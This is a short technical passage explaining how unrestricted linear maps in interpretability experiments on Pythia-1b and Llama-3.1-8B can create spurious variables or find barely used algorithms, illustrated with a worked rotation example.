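The later paper *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a linear map can also create a variable. The experiment tested Pythia-1b on a rule that English doesn't have, in which "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are". It used a rotation followed by an unrestricted linear map on only two coordinates. Swapping one of these coordinates strongly shifted the model's verb choice according to the subject's gender.

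A simplified example shows how this can happen. Let $g$ be $-1$ for a man and $+1$ for a woman, and let $n$ control the verb, with negative values giving "is" and positive values "are". Both subjects are singular, so $n = -0.5$ for each. Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$u = \frac{g+n}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{g-n}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Replacing the man's $u$ with the woman's and rotating back gives $g = 0$ and $n = +0.5$, so the verb becomes "are". The model's choice of verb did not depend on gender, but the rotation mixed the gender and number coordinates, so the swap turned a difference in gender into a change in grammatical number.

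The same type of map can also seem to find a plausible algorithm that the model hardly uses. For two-digit addition in Llama-3.1-8B, it seemed to find a variable for carrying the one, but deleting the two dimensions the map used lowered the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model hardly needed those dimensions, but not proof, because Sutter and colleagues note that models can sometimes compensate for deleted parts.

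They did not test random networks, and doing so might not have exposed the problem for the invented gender rule. Pretraining makes a noun's gender easier to extract and gives the model control over verb number, and the map depends on both. A pretrained network could therefore beat a random one on this test without following the rule.
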